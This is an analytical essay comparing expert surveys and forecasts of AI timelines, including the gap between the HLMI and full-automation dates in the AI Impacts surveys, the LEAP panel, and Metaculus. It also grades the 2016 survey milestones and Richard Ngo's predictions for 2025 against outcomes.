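The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

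Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the gap between their forecast dates the weirdest part of the survey. He asked whether respondents really imagined that AI could do everything better than people, including AI research, and that the world would then stay normal for two generations.

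Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when four specific jobs would be automated and think of one that would be among the last automated, which may have made full automation seem further off. Some may have thought of occupations as physical and tasks as mental. Others may have estimated when firms would adopt the machines, even though both questions told them to consider only feasibility.

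Disruption is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 2023 dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, fit a simple curve on which the chance that HLMI has not arrived halves every 24 years. On that curve, the chance of HLMI reaches 93% by 2116. To bring that down to the 50% they gave for full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents would have to assign a 46% chance to a disaster that stops AI for good. Even then, the 10% date for FAOL would be about 2030, not the 2037 that respondents gave, so something else must have delayed the early part of the forecast.

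The effect of thinking about particular jobs seems a more promising explanation. A person asked about "every task" may picture the general arrival of human-level AI, while a person who has just named the hardest job they can think of will date that job. An older survey gives this idea some support. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could automate. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 60% in ten years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. This put 99% of tasks at 2068, several years later than the 2016 and 2022 surveys put *every* task. The samples differed, but people seem to think of the last few difficult tasks when asked about a percentage and not when asked about "every" task.

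The conference survey is useful because each respondent dated several nested thresholds, and the results put no higher threshold before a lower one. Respondents also expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as getting from the 2018 level to 90%.

Even the form of the question has a large effect on forecasts. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving, and the other half gave its chance of arriving by given years. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The AI Impacts surveys average the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

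AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting a single median year. It pools the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) and reports a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a sensible way to show how unsure researchers are. It also means that we should treat HLMI and FAOL as nearly the same milestone, not as successive stages of AI progress. The decades between their forecast dates reflect how people answer questions more than how AI will progress.

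### Other forecasters and other thresholds

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record) about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The comparison uses people's performance in 2025, so the target doesn't move as workers improve.

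The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance by roughly 2057, assuming the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

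Some of the panel's questions ask panelists to predict what other panelists will think, and readers have mistaken the answers for forecasts about AI itself. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported from an earlier round that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report after criticism. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say the rapid scenario matched reality most closely.

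The panel's forecast for a nearer milestone looks too slow. The experts' median date for a model that succeeds 80% of the time on METR's software tasks of eight hours or more was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at that success rate was 1.5 hours, and both groups expected about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was at least 16 hours, about five times as long. If the same ratio holds for Astra, whose 50% horizon is about a working week, its 80% horizon is already around eight hours. This estimate is rough because METR's tasks have changed since the spring, but it would mean that AI reached the milestone within months of the forecast.

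Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions on general AI, and its users have predicted that "weakly general" AI will arrive several years before the "first general" AI. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school-leaving mathematics test and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To count as the first general AI, it must pass a longer and harder Turing test, answer expert questions in many subjects, write good code and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The second date therefore depends partly on progress in robotics, since a system that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the car would not qualify.

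Looser definitions produce much earlier dates. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. This is much less demanding than outperforming the top tenth of professionals in every occupation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technical breakthrough, while a little over half said the same about AGI.

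Slightly more respondents, 26.2%, thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help. This puts self-improvement before AGI, which agrees with Cotra's order and conflicts with the 2016 survey, but the difference is only about four people.

### Grading the 2016 milestones

Enough time has passed to test the 2016 survey's forecasts. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks and several jobs, and the table compares twelve of these forecasts with AI capabilities in late 2026. Each forecast is the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this happening.

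| Milestone | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop worker | 2022 | Not shown |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Reached, probably by 2023 |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Reached in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
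| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Arguable |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Not reached; driverless on some routes |
| Do a retail salesperson's job | 2031 | Not reached |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No known case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Almost certainly reached |
| Do a surgeon's job | 2053 | Not reached |
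| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which to prove | 2059 | Arguable |
| Do an AI researcher's job | 2096 to 2140, by region | Not reached |

Several of these verdicts can be disputed. The essay milestone also requires passing plagiarism detectors. A newly written essay has no source to match, though software that looks for AI writing might flag it. The song milestone requires only a song good enough for the charts. Many listeners can't distinguish AI songs from human ones, but popularity also depends on fame and marketing, so a song's failure to chart doesn't show that it wasn't good enough. A publisher could also have released an AI-written bestseller without saying so.

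The verdict on the Putnam competition is inferred from models' results at the olympiad and on FrontierMath. It is less clear whether models have reached the milestone for mathematics research, which requires a system to work alone and choose its own theorems. November's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't meet that requirement even if it holds up, because a person worked on it with Claude.

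Forecasts about jobs are harder to grade than forecasts about tasks. Driverless trucks carry freight on some American highways, but a truck driver also loads, inspects and secures the cargo, and drives on roads that nobody has mapped for the software. Forecasters in these surveys also predict when something becomes feasible, not when someone does it. The 2023 survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year, so nobody can prove that a robot shop assistant is still infeasible. Laundry is a fairer test, since several robotics companies have tried hard to automate it.

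We can test the order by pairing each milestone that AI has reached with each one it hasn't, leaving out the two arguable cases. The four reached and six unreached milestones make 24 pairs. The 2016 respondents expected the reached milestone first in 17 of them, compared with an average of 12 for guessing. All seven failures involve laundry, which respondents expected too early, or the Putnam competition, which they expected too late. If mathematics research also counts as reached, the score falls to 18 out of 30, and every failure still involves laundry or mathematics.

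The score depends on the choice of rows, and the respondents would have scored higher on a list with more word games and fewer robots. They correctly expected translation and essays to come before surgery and novels. But they underestimated how quickly AI would master a subject in which software can check answers, and they overestimated how quickly it would learn to handle cloth. The arguments from verifiability and dexterity would have corrected both mistakes.

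### Wrong dates and wrong order

A forecaster can get every date wrong and still get the order right. If all the milestones arrive five years early, or in half the expected time, their order doesn't change. It changes only when the errors for two milestones differ by more than the predicted gap between them. The Atari forecast was five years too late and the essay forecast about three, but both games and essays came before novels, as expected. The Putnam forecast was more than twenty years too late, so the competition came before truck driving, shop work and novels, when it was expected to come after them.

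Forecasters can also get the order of milestones right but the time between them wrong. The 2016 respondents expected AI to need 24 years to get from writing good school essays to matching the best Putnam entrants, but it took at most three and a half. That is a serious mistake for someone preparing for the effects of AI.

Researchers' forecasts for distant milestones have moved much more than those for nearby ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for the 32 tasks included in both moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 moved later. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their HLMI date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, while several near-term milestones moved earlier. The change in HLMI was not statistically significant, since few people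 took part in both rounds.

These revisions make the expected gap between AI doing a particular task and AI doing everything the least reliable part of the order. The gap had shrunk considerably by 2024, although nobody had demonstrated a new way of getting from one to the other. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and people seem to have revised their expectations of the future as a whole.

The surveys have other weaknesses as evidence about order. Researchers didn't ask respondents to rank the 32 tasks. Each respondent gave dates for only a few, and some tasks got as few as 24 answers, so small differences between dates mean little. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that their answers differ so widely that most must be far from the truth. An average of many poor guesses can still be good if the guesses are wrong in different directions,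 but on mathematics most seem to have been wrong in the same direction.

The samples may also miss some of the best-informed people. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey recruits from. The answers were over 18 months old when the results came out.

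Forecasts based on job descriptions haven't done obviously better than surveys. In 2017, Frey and Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each occupation. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compares their ranking with an index of AI agent use in each occupation and finds a correlation of only 0.33. Management analysts and natural sciences managers ranked low on risk but are high on agent use, while the reverse is true of tyre builders and tapers, who finish plasterboard walls. The index draws on agent configurations posted to GitHub, which over-represents people who work with software, and using an agent isn't the same as being replaced by one. Still, the error is in a familiar direction. Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over routine manual work, but people who work with information have been the first to use agents.

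### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Richard Ngo made more specific predictions in May 2023, when he published the t-AGI scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He listed ten things he thought neural networks would more likely than not do by the end of 2025, and four that the best people would still do better, though more slowly. The table shows how the clearest of the ten and all of the four turned out.

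| Prediction | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps by itself, except the most complex | Mostly right |
| AI beats any person at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes | Wrong |
| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Arguable |
| AI writes award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books | No clear case |
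| AI reviews papers better than most peer reviewers | Unsettled |
| AI writes better real-world plans than any one person | Untested |
| People are still better at writing novels | Right |
| People are still better at pursuing a plan over several days | Right |
| People are still better at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems | Right |
| People are still better at typical manual work | Right |

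Ngo gave each of his ten predictions a chance of more than 50%. A forecaster who gives ten events a 60% chance each should expect about four to fail, so a few misses are consistent with good judgement, and a perfect score would have suggested that he was too cautious. He also said that his real expectations were nearer two years, but that he had allowed two and three-quarters because people would apply different standards.

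Some of the predictions are almost impossible to grade. One forecaster clarified that "better plans than any one person" meant better on average across a wide range of fields. For example, AI would write better business plans than any single human across all the firms that the consultancy McKinsey has advised. Nobody has run that comparison. Whether AI could make a five-minute film depends on how much a person is allowed to do to join the clips together.

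The clear miss is the most interesting result because it contradicts Ngo's own scale. He placed simple computer tasks at one minute and developing an app at one day, so AI should have mastered simple computer tasks long before app development. But in Epoch AI's trial in early 2026, Claude could build a working website, which takes a person days, yet had trouble copying and pasting text, which takes minutes. The word "any" makes the prediction harder to satisfy, since failure on one awkward program is enough to refute it. But even a looser version, covering most ten-minute tasks, would have been doubtful at the time.

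Ngo was much better at predicting what AI would not do. Models' 50% horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours at the end of 2025, so people were still better at plans that take days. A year later, a reader of the list would be less confident that humans still lead in long plans and mathematics. People's advantages in novels and manual work have held up better, which fits the argument from checkable feedback.

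In a reply at the time, Daniel Kokotajlo largely agreed with Ngo's order but not with his timing. He expected AI to be able to do everything on the second list by the end of 2027, except perhaps manual work, which might take another year or two. With a year left, his forecast looks most plausible for plans over several days and for new theorems, and least plausible for novels.
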